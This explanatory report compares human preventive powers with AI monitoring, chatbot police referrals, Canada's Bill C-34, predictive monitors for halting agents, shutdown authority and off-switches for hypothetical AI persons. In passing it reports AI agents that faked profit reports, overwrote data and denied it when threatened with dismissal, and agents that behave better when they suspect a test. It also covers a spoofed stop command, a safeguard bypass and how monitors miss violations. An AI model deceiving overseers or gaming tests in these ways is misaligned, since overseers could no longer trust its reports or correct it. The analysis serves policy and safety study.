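Vague categories can expand without anyone deciding to expand them. A reviewer might flag a threat as "extremist", then a joke that resembles the threat, then a song lyric that resembles the joke. The reviewer would probably not have flagged the lyric if it had come first.

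### Three American powers that grew

A preventive power can also grow because there is more harm to prevent. Three American examples have figures good enough to help distinguish this kind of growth from spread to new uses.

#### Federal detention before trial

In *Salerno* the Supreme Court called detention before trial "the carefully limited exception". By 2010 three out of four federal defendants were in detention.

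According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 24% of federal defendants stayed in jail until trial in 1983, the year before the Bail Reform Act, and 29% did in 1985. The rise was small partly because judges already held many such defendants by setting bail they could not pay. A later series, in Thomas Cohen's *Pretrial Detention and Misconduct in Federal District Courts, 1995–2010* (2013), shows the rate rising from 59% to 76% and the number of people detained from about 27,000 to 76,600. The two series use different definitions, so joining them may overstate the growth.

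Much of the rise in detention after 1995 came from prosecutors charging many more immigration cases. Courts detain the great majority of those defendants, often because they might flee rather than because they might hurt someone. To use invented numbers, suppose courts consistently detain 90% of immigration defendants and 55% of everyone else. If immigration cases grow from 12% to 40% of the total, the overall detention rate rises from 59% to 69% without any judge becoming stricter.

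Pretrial detention in federal drug cases looks like scope creep. Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, judges must presume that some defendants should stay in jail before trial, including anyone charged with a drug offence that carries a maximum of ten years or more. Congress was worried about major traffickers, but that maximum also applies to many minor ones. Amaryllis Austin, in *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates* (2017), found that the presumption applied in more than 40% of the federal cases studied. Among defendants whom a risk assessment tool placed in its lowest risk category, courts released about 68% of those covered by the presumption and 94% of the rest. More serious charges may explain part of that gap, but the presumption seems to keep many people in jail who are rated low-risk.

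#### Commitment of sex offenders

In 1990, after a man it had released attacked a young boy, Washington State passed the first modern law for committing sex offenders who have finished their sentences. About 20 states and the federal government now have such laws, and by 2020 roughly 6,000 people were being held under them.

A single failure can lead officials to use a preventive power much more often. In 2003 Minnesota's corrections department released Alfonso Rodriguez without referring him for civil commitment, and six months later he kidnapped and murdered a student, Dru Sjodin. The department then began referring far more offenders to prosecutors. The state's Legislative Auditor reported that the number of people in the commitment programme rose from 149 in 2000 to 575 in 2010, and that holding someone there cost about three times as much as prison.

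Reoffending had been falling before the murder. Minnesota's corrections department found that 17% of sex offenders released in 1990 were convicted of another sex crime within three years, compared with 3% of those released in 2002. Grant Duwe (2014), who worked for the department, estimated that if the state had released a group committed between 2004 and 2006, about 9% would have been reconvicted of a sex crime within four years and about 28% over their lifetimes. Some of these commitments therefore probably prevented terrible crimes. But the rise in commitments followed one notorious case rather than an increase in danger. In 2015 a federal judge found the programme unconstitutional, noting that it had never fully discharged anyone in about 20 years. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2017.

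#### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 Chicago police began using a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated as most likely to be involved in a shooting, based largely on whom they had been arrested with. The aim was to warn them and offer them help. Data the city published in 2017 contained scores for 398,684 people.

The second figure counts everyone with a score, including people the police never approached, so it overstates the growth in interventions. But it shows how easily a scoring system can expand once it exists. Because officers could look up the scores, they could use them for purposes well beyond offering help.

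*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a federally funded study by researchers at RAND, a policy institute, evaluated the first version of Chicago's list. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, which suggests that officers were using the list to find suspects. Over the following year, people on the list were killed at nearly 50 times the average rate for Chicago residents, so the algorithm had found people at unusual risk. But only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, and the police had no effective plan for the people the algorithm found.

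Later versions used different formulas and may have predicted better. But the city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the scores were unreliable and that the model could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction. The inspector general also found that the police had trained officers poorly and controlled access badly. The police had stopped using the model in November 2019.

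### Growth that answers a real need

Extending a preventive power can be justified. An extension is easier to defend if the harm has become more common, if someone has tested the power on the new group, or if an accountable body has openly approved the new use. The EU's addition of two AI practices to its prohibited list in July 2026 is easier to defend on these grounds because image generators had made a known harm much easier to commit, and legislators voted on specific wording. A law authorized Minnesota's expansion, but the danger had not increased. Chicago's expansion went ahead without good evidence that the original list helped anyone.

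OpenAI's recent changes are harder to judge. Its new limits for teenagers cover practical information about weapons and security systems even when a question looks harmless. Constantin reports that the company keeps checking signals such as behaviour to predict who is under 18, and that adults it misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for temporary pauses. These measures reach more people and use the monitor's findings for a new purpose, informing parents.

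Withholding details about a lock does most 15-year-olds very little harm, and many parents would want to know about a ban for violence. The alert is riskier because it may tell an abusive parent that their child has been writing about violence at home. OpenAI should therefore evaluate the alert separately and not assume that evidence for the ban also justifies it.

### Preventive powers can also shrink

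State psychiatric hospitals, the largest preventive system in American history, held about 559,000 patients in 1955 and hold fewer than 40,000 today. New drugs, court rulings and changes in federal funding all contributed to the decline, though some people who would once have been in these hospitals are now in jails and nursing homes.

Britain placed only 52 people under control orders between 2005 and 2011. Parliament then replaced the orders with milder measures that lasted at most two years, a limit it raised to five years in 2021. Among AI companies, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier within two months and abandoned its hidden safeguard in a day.

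These reversals suggest that preventive powers are cut back when their use puts pressure on those who hold them. Each hospital patient cost the state money every day, so legislators had a reason to release people. Each control order took up the time of ministers, police and judges. Anthropic heard from paying customers. A provider whose monitor quietly flags a few thousand powerless users faces none of this pressure, so it is more likely to keep extending the monitor's use unless something else forces it to stop and review that use.

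### Canada's Bill C-34

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, which would also regulate AI chatbots. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), each large chatbot operator would have to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish most of it. The plan must include:

1. the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to tell the police about content suggesting a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person;
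2. how many times it notified a law enforcement agency of such content;
3. the name of each agency it notified;
4. the circumstances of each notification, which the operator must leave out of the public version.

The bill does not require operators to notify the police, and an operator with no criteria for doing so could apparently state that it has none. It does require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation at once if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt anyone, including themselves, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The responsible minister must order a review within three years of the review section taking effect, and every five years after that. The report must recommend whether to make police notification compulsory.

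#### The case for disclosure without a duty to report

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is one of the bill's leading critics, but he supports this part of it in *Everything All At Once*. He argues that forcing AI companies to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. He thinks lawmakers should first make companies disclose their policies and decide later whether that is enough.

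Reviewing first makes sense because nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations a reporting duty would cover. But the review could bias the later decision, because counting only missed threats will almost always give a reason to report more. The bill requires the minister, after consulting the RCMP, to analyse how effectively operators' measures ensure that dangerous content reaches the police. It does not require the minister to count how many of the people reported were harmless.

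An operator that started telling the police about fraud or drug use would also not have to include those notifications in its count, since they do not involve a risk of death or serious injury. The bill's list for chatbots does not mention account bans either. The Commission could add both by regulation, and it should, because otherwise the published total could stay flat while the operator used its monitor for more purposes.

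#### Would penalties push companies to over-report?

Luke Neilson, whose organisation is campaigning against Bill C-34, argues in an *Epoch Times* article that vague duties and heavy penalties will lead companies to send false positives to the police. The Commission could impose penalties of up to 3% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. Fines for offences could reach 5% of global revenue or $20 million, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

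Reporting by American banks gives some support to this argument. Banks must report suspicious transactions, face penalties if they don't, and have legal protection when they do, so they have a clear incentive to file. They and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in 2023, compared with about 62,000 from banks in 1996, the system's first year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, a median of only 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. However, banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and a report can be useful without any follow-up.

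Bill C-34 is different because it doesn't require operators to notify the police, so it has no penalty for failing to. Neilson also suggests that the crisis services might include the RCMP. Even then, the operator would only have to direct the user to the service, not send it the conversation. The objection applies more strongly to the bill's indirect effects. An operator needs to scan conversations to know when to interrupt them, and it may then be afraid to ignore the messages it has flagged. After a shooting, a company that had published a low number of notifications would look careless. Over-reporting carries no comparable risk, because the bill doesn't require companies to count mistaken reports.

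#### What the bill leaves open

Under the bill, chatbot operators would have to guard against harmful behaviours that include encouraging violence, posing as a doctor and "any other type of behaviour specified in the regulations". To add a behaviour, the Commission would have to publish the proposal and invite comments, but would not need a vote in Parliament. Cabinet could also bring other kinds of online service under parts of the law. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counts 50 key decisions that the bill defers, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission, which does not yet exist.

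Some flexibility is necessary, since a law that listed every danger from chatbots would soon be out of date. But the bill's minister, Marc Miller, has already said he is interested in extending it to large gaming platforms such as Roblox, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). As of 5 December the bill was before a House of Commons committee with one day of public testimony left, and amendments were due in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which changes succeed. The bill must then pass the Senate, and cabinet will choose when its provisions take effect.

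### What OpenAI's transparency reports count

Canada's disclosure rule would fill a real gap. OpenAI regularly publishes how often governments ask it for information about users:

| Period | Requests for data other than content | Requests for content | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

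The total number of requests for OpenAI's data rose elevenfold in 18 months. ChatGPT's growth probably explains some of this, but investigators may also be learning that chat logs make good evidence. If so, they are finding a new use for conversations that people began for advice or company, without any change to the monitor. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309 requests, and to only one of the ten emergency requests.

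OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they detect. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, so the figure is not a count of suspects.

The page has no count of referrals for violence, which are the reports that OpenAI makes by choice. The figure of more than 200 came from a company announcement, and Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including account bans, the number of chats it ends automatically, or error rates for its age predictions in its promised safety report. To show whether referrals are spreading, OpenAI would need to publish them by type of harm, using consistent definitions, along with the number of users. If referrals and users both double, the threshold for referral may not have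 changed.

### Which limits would work?

The obvious limit is a closed list of harms. *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (de Mello Barreto, 2025), suggests that any government-mandated monitoring could be limited to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure. That would prevent most expansion to new uses, but it would also exclude school shootings. Providers will want a longer list, and they can add to it as the EU did, by announcing a specific change and giving reasons. Each entry has to be narrow. The Bail Reform Act also had a list, but its entry for drug offences was broad enough to cover minor dealers.

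Expiry dates force somebody to reconsider a power, though they often fail to end it. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Supporters of Bill C-34 call its proposed ban on social media accounts for under-16s temporary, but the MP Tamara Kronis pointed out that it has no expiry date (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). A provider could do better by having each new monitoring category switch off after a year unless staff show that it catches real threats at an acceptable rate of false positives. For the gravest harms, where switching off by default is risky, the provider could require the same evidence but keep the monitor running during the review.

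Restrictions on reusing data would address the problem Singapore had. De Mello Barreto proposes deleting collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserves it, and barring the police from using it for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they find evidence of something else. Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. An absolute bar goes too far, because if a reviewer looking for biological weapons finds a believable plan to kill a named person tonight, the provider should be free to report it. An exception for imminent threats to life would cover that case. A broader exception for "other serious crimes" would permit most of the reuse that the restrictions are meant to prevent.

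Deletion can also destroy the evidence that a wrongly banned user needs for an appeal. Bill C-34 has a sensible compromise for social media, though not for chatbots. Operators that remove violent content must keep it for a year and then destroy it, with exceptions such as court orders. An AI provider could similarly keep flagged messages for a fixed time, but let only appeals staff and auditors open them after the first review.

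Publishing referral counts takes little effort and makes the other limits easier to enforce. The names of the agencies that receive referrals may be as useful as the totals. If an immigration authority appeared on a list that had contained only police forces, outsiders would learn of a new use the company might never have announced. Publishing counts can also create pressure to report more, so a provider should also publish how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, as far as the police will say.

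An outside auditor can check what the counts leave out, such as whether reviewers have started reading a category more broadly. But an audit may change little if nobody has to act on it. Chicago's police kept their list for three years after RAND found no benefit from the first version. The auditor also has to be independent of whoever wants the power extended. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler describes how OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, has asked MPs to make the Digital Safety Commission more independent. A provider could give an audit more force by having a new category lapse on its expiry date unless the auditor has examined a random sample of its flags and published the error rate.

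## Stopping AI agents on a prediction

On the usual view, an AI agent has no rights to lose when a monitor halts it. The loss falls on the user who set the task and on anyone relying on the result. The provider has to notify these people, and they may have a good reason to object.

A flag on an agent is weak evidence against its user, because the agent may do something the user never asked for, such as deleting contracts when told to tidy an inbox. An outsider may also have taken control of the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article about interrupting dangerous systems, describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had copied the owner's display name. A provider that halts an agent should therefore decide separately whether it has any reason to suspend the user.

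### Why an agent is easier to stop than a person

A provider can often save an agent's working state, pause it, and resume it an hour later from the same point, whereas nobody can give back a month that a person spent in jail. The provider can also read the log of the agent's commands and messages, as long as the agent cannot edit that log. Perez cites a case study in which AI agents threatened with dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied having done so.

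Replaying the situation can also show what the agent would have done if it had not been stopped. A court never learns what a defendant it jails would have done if free. A provider can copy a halted agent into an isolated environment with fake accounts and let it continue. If the provider does this 100 times and the agent breaks a rule in three runs, the true risk was probably between 1% and 9%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test matches the real situation. A fake bank may accept a payment that the real one would reject, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

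One finding may also apply to every copy of an agent. If a replay exposes a fault in the underlying model, the provider can correct it in all of them, whereas a finding about one angry user is no evidence about the next. But the provider can just as easily apply a mistaken finding to every copy. Copies also differ in their instructions and permissions, so a finding about one may not hold for another. For example, an agent that can only read invoices cannot send money to the wrong person.

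An American district court faced a similar problem after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, when the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. As Perez recounts, the court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Copies of one model resemble each other far more than oil rigs do, so a provider has a better case for halting them together. It should still check which copies can cause the predicted harm.

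### Halfway through a payment or a hospital task

Suppose an agent is paying the wages of 400 employees. After 180 transfers, the monitor predicts that the agent will soon make a payment above $10,000 without the required approval, and halts the job. The other 220 employees go unpaid until someone notices. If a manager then restarts the job from the beginning, 180 people get paid twice. The monitor may have been right about the large payment, but it could have held that payment for approval and let the wages go through.

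Stopping an AI agent partway through a hospital task can endanger a patient. Suppose an agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and has cancelled the old prescription but not yet entered the new one. If a monitor stops the agent then, the patient is left with neither drug, and anyone who reads the record may assume a doctor intended this.

Perez compares such tasks to a chemical plant, where cutting the power without regard to heat and pressure can cause the explosion the operator wanted to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a fixed order. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but does not define the term. For the payroll agent, a safe state might mean finishing the current transfer, holding the rest and listing who has been paid. The hospital agent could complete or reverse the change it is making, then pass the open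 orders to a nurse.

People who stop a machine for a good reason can overlook what depends on it. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train full of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and without it the pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

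The more harm a halt does, the higher the risk must be to justify it. A halt does this harm whether or not the prediction was right, so Mayson's break-even formula applies, with the harm from the halt in place of the harm from detention. Suppose a wrong prescription would do 100 units of harm and an abrupt halt would do 20. The hospital should then halt the agent only if the risk of a wrong prescription is above 20%. If the agent can instead pause after completing its current change, the pause might do only 1 unit of harm, which lowers the threshold to 1%. Some of the harm from the prescription may happen before the pause. If a tenth of it does, the threshold is 1 ÷ 90, or about 1.1%, still far below 20%. A hospital may therefore gain more from planning a safe pause than from buying a more accurate monitor.

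Perez proposes delaying some actions so that they can still be reversed if the agent is halted. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a company could keep deleted files recoverable. The delay should apply only where the possible harm justifies it, since some actions are dangerous to postpone. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running while an AI system is off. A hospital, for example, would need enough staff and records to triage patients. The requirement would protect people who depend on an agent's work but have no contract with its provider and may not know that the agent exists.

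### A monitor that looks a few steps ahead

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe a monitor that tries to intervene before an agent breaks a rule. It borrows from formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to check safety-critical software, and works like this:

1. Someone writes each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually". An example is "always, if a payment exceeds $10,000, a person has approved it".
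2. After each step, a labeller records which basic facts are now true, such as "this payment exceeds $10,000". The labeller can itself be a language model.
3. The monitor works out what each rule still requires. If a rule says that the agent must pick something up and later put it down, then once the agent has picked it up, only putting it down remains.
4. The monitor runs the agent's model forward several times from the current point and checks whether each simulated continuation breaks a rule within the next k steps.
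5. If the share that does so reaches a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

The estimate is a simple fraction:

estimated risk = continuations that break a rule within k steps ÷ continuations simulated

If 6 out of 20 continuations break the rule, the estimated risk is 30%, and a monitor with a 25% threshold intervenes. This is a clearer trigger than a classifier's score because it explicitly estimates the chance that a specific rule will be broken within a stated number of steps. The monitor also records the steps that led to any violation it finds, which would give a user something specific to dispute.

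The method has some less obvious limits. A rule that the agent must "eventually" pay an invoice can never be broken at any particular moment, because the agent might still pay tomorrow, so the person writing the rule has to add a deadline. The simulated continuations also contain no new outside information, so the method cannot predict that a bank will reject a transfer or that a nurse will correct an order.

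Small samples cause errors too. If the monitor simulates only five continuations and intervenes when at least one breaks a rule, an agent with a true risk of 5% will trigger it 23% of the time. Simulating 100 continuations gives a much steadier estimate, but if each is three steps long, the monitor has to generate 300 simulated steps for every real one.

#### What the experiments measured

Alamdari and colleagues tested the monitor in three simulated environments: a delivery problem with trucks and parcels, a cooking game, and a game about school science experiments. They set k to 3 and ran each method 40 times in each environment. Agents knew the rules and had instructions to follow them, but sometimes broke them anyway. When the estimated risk passed the threshold, the monitor did one of three things:

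- It generated five alternative actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It reminded the agent of the rule it seemed about to break.
- It took the next action from a second copy of the model that had been told only to obey the rules.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations, and the agents completed their tasks about as well as before. None of the interventions halted the agent, so the result is encouraging for gentle correction but isn't evidence about halting an agent in the middle of a payment.

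The error rates are incomplete. In separate tests of the labeller, language models identified the basic facts correctly 77% to 79% of the time in the truck problem, 87% to 99% in the cooking game and 98% to 99% in the science game. Even 98% may be too low for a long task. If a verdict depends on 50 labels, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%, though many wrong labels would not change the verdict.

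The results also do not show how many interventions were unnecessary. A monitor that corrected the agent at every step might also reduce violations. The agents' steady performance suggests that needless corrections did little damage in these games, but a provider that wants to halt real work would need to measure false alarms directly, which it could do by running the monitor silently in a simulation.

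Perez cites another predictive monitor, SafetyDrift, which caught 94.7% of violations an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. That much warning is useful when an agent reaches a violation through small steps that each look reasonable. But the catch rate does not measure how many harmless tasks the monitor would interrupt.

The same information matters for coding agents, which many businesses already use. Anthropic has promised about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, but that figure is relative to the earlier safeguards and combines correct interventions with mistaken ones. A 60% cut would leave 4% of sessions interrupted if the earlier safeguards had interrupted 10%, but 0.4% if they had interrupted 1%. A business deciding whether to let an agent work overnight needs to know roughly how often it will be interrupted.

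### Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence

A monitor can estimate a risk, but someone has to decide what action the estimate permits. Perez argues that the image of a "kill switch" hides this problem. Anyone setting up a system for stopping a machine has to decide what people can physically interrupt, who may do it, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator: there is a red button, anyone may press it, the danger is visible and no expertise is needed. Even so, people make both kinds of mistake. For more than 20 minutes in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator without pressing the button, and he later died. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only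 after an escalator strangled someone.

Agents are harder because several companies usually control different parts of one system. The language model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions such as sending an email. Perez identifies six places to interrupt the combination, none of which stops everything:

| What someone shuts off | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
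|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Access to a tool | Business using the agent | The agent may find another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | That business or a cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
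| Access to processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| Electricity | Utility or data centre | Logs may be damaged |

None of these recalls an email or reverses a payment. This matters for wrongful stops as well as missed ones, because a partial halt can be as disruptive as a full one without preventing the harm.

#### Triggers and authority

Existing law leaves companies much of the decision about when to stop an AI system. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. Under the EU's AI Act, a business using a high-risk system must suspend it if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. But the provider writes the instructions, and the business usually cannot inspect the model. Public authorities can order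 a system off the market in some circumstances, but the Act gives them no power to press the stop button that it requires.

South Korea's government can require an emergency shutdown without relying on the company's own judgement. The head of a central government agency may require one "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body exists to use it.

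Perez proposes letting a public agency order cloud companies, model hosts and similar firms to interrupt particular agents when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would identify the activity, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. It would also state the conditions for resuming the agents and who may certify that those conditions have been met. Affected parties would get prompt review, and the order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed.

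These conditions are sensible and close to those courts impose on preventive restraints of people. The main difficulty is speed, because an agent can empty an account in seconds, long before an official could draft an order. Public orders are therefore better suited to a known fault affecting many agents over days. For a single agent, the business has to choose the rules and thresholds in advance and let the monitor act on them, and the reasons and review come afterwards.

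Businesses also need to protect agents against false stop commands. The stranger who copied the owner's name caused a wrongful stop without any monitor making a mistake. Perez proposes that a system outside the agent check who sent the command and whether they have the authority to give it. This check conflicts with the main advantage of the escalator's stop button, which is that anyone can use it. Perez therefore suggests that equipment such as a connected oven have a manual control that anyone present can press, but that remote commands require authentication.

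In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. It let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". The order had no end date, and the regulator lifted it in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each plane needed before flying again. An order against an AI agent could likewise let tasks in progress reach a safe point, then require proof of a particular fix before the agent resumes.

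### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied what happens in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method, then had two language models from rival companies independently classify the other 1,400 under fixed instructions. Perez excluded 187 of these because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

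In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The remaining 241 stopped in the following ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agents, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Giving officials more power to halt agents would therefore achieve little unless companies also build in ways to halt them.

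Agents were stopped more often than other systems, in 32% of 120 incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. But the study counts driverless cars and robots as agents. Only six of the 30 agent cases with missing technology involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about systems that handle payments or write code.

The classification is also uncertain. Across the incidents, the two models agreed 80% of the time on what stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved disagreements using rules set beforehand, then rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. The legal category is large partly because Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although reliable screening for them is not technically feasible either.

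Even the definition of a stop is hard to apply. Perez does not count a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots days after one hit a child, because the harm was over. But Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Both companies acted after an injury and may have prevented another.

The database's omissions are the bigger problem for a provider setting a threshold. Perez points out that a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. A stop that interrupts harmless work is also unlikely to appear, because the database collects harms that AI systems cause. The 80% figure therefore shows only that people seldom interrupted in time the systems that did enough damage to be recorded, and it is not evidence that monitors should halt more agents.

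### The June 2026 directive

The most prominent AI shutdown of 2026 was based on a prediction that the public never saw. On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including any agent running on either model.

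According to Perez, the government cited national security authorities but did not publish the directive, state its legal basis or disclose a specific finding. The known part of its reasoning is that it had learned of the Amazon report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

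The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. On 12 June nobody could rule out that a method that had got past Fable 5's classifiers once would get past them again for something worse. If it did, attackers could have used the model for weeks while experts argued. Suspending access was reversible, and publishing the evidence might have taught others the method.

That justifies a short suspension better than it justifies the way the government imposed this one. The government could have published a summary, as courts have required in terrorism cases, without describing the method. The order was also a poor fit for the danger, because an American could use the same bypass as a foreigner. A rule based on nationality would have left many possible attackers with access while excluding foreign nationals who posed no threat. The order led to a general shutdown only because Anthropic could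 not tell which users were foreign nationals. Export controls may have been the fastest power available, since the executive order on AI issued that month did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

Anthropic knew about the report and could answer it, but its customers lost access without a hearing and could not know when they would get it back. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the researchers were right about the old safeguards, the shutdown was probably unnecessary, though the government could not have been sure of that on the first day.

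Perez sees something useful in how the government and the company restored access. They identified a defect, tested a fix and reopened in stages, but nobody had published those conditions in advance. A developer that loses a model this way should know from the start what it has to prove, and the government should have to justify the suspension again after a few days to continue it.

### If an AI were a legal person

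All of this assumes that the agent is owed nothing. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that even if the law recognised some future AI system as a person with a right to continued existence, the government could still require it to have an off-switch. They do not think that current language models qualify as persons, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

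"Person" here means a natural person, the legal category for human beings, whose basic rights the state recognises and cannot simply cancel. A company is also a person in law, but the state creates companies and can dissolve them, so an AI with only a company's status would pose no new problem.

The argument depends on the difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends the system and preserves its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its current state so that it can resume later, while a kill-switch destroys the system. Alexander and Simon argue that a suspended system continues to exist according to many leading theories of identity. Computers work in separate steps, so a suspension is only an unusually long gap between two steps.

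Suspension resembles quarantine, involuntary commitment or pretrial detention more than execution. Governments also have a duty to protect human life, which can justify restricting another person's liberty. Alexander and Simon conclude that the law would permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation relevant to safety, subject to periodic or continual review. They also conclude that permanent deletion would be much harder to defend.

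Some prominent people think that rights would make AI more dangerous by making a threatening system harder to shut down. Alexander and Simon name the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman. Alexander and Simon reply that a system facing deletion at any moment has a reason to resist, whereas one with rights may cooperate, and that this cooperation justifies the extra procedure. That is possible, but only if the system believes its rights will be respected. A hostile system could also use a hearing to gain time. The law could prevent that by suspending the system first and holding the hearing afterwards, as it does in other emergencies.

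Another objection is that suspension, though reversible, may never be reversed. A system that stays off for 50 years, while its hardware becomes obsolete and its owner goes bankrupt, is hardly better off than one that was deleted. Review would have to include a real possibility of release, and somebody would have to pay to preserve the system in the meantime.

American law also restricts confinement more than the comparison suggests. In *Foucha* the Supreme Court refused to let Louisiana hold a man indefinitely just because he might be dangerous, even though the state reviewed his case. An AI person that had committed no crime and had no illness could make the same argument. Quarantine is a better precedent because it applies to people who have done nothing wrong. But it usually ends when the infection does, and a dangerous ability may never go away.

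A suspended system also cannot speak at its own hearing. A court could appoint a lawyer, or let the system run in isolation long enough to answer questions. If the court starts a copy instead, it has to decide whether the copy is the same person as the suspended system. Deciding this takes much more work when 10,000 copies are running. One hearing for all of them would be efficient, but it would deny each copy the chance to show that it differs from the one that caused the alarm.

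Detention and quarantine laws restrain particular people once there is evidence about them, but a mandatory off-switch would be built into every AI person before it had done anything. A government could not justify fitting every front door with a remote lock by pointing out that it sometimes quarantines the sick, even if it promised to use the locks only during epidemics. The best reply is that police can usually find and arrest a dangerous human, but an AI system might copy itself to another country before anyone obtained an order.
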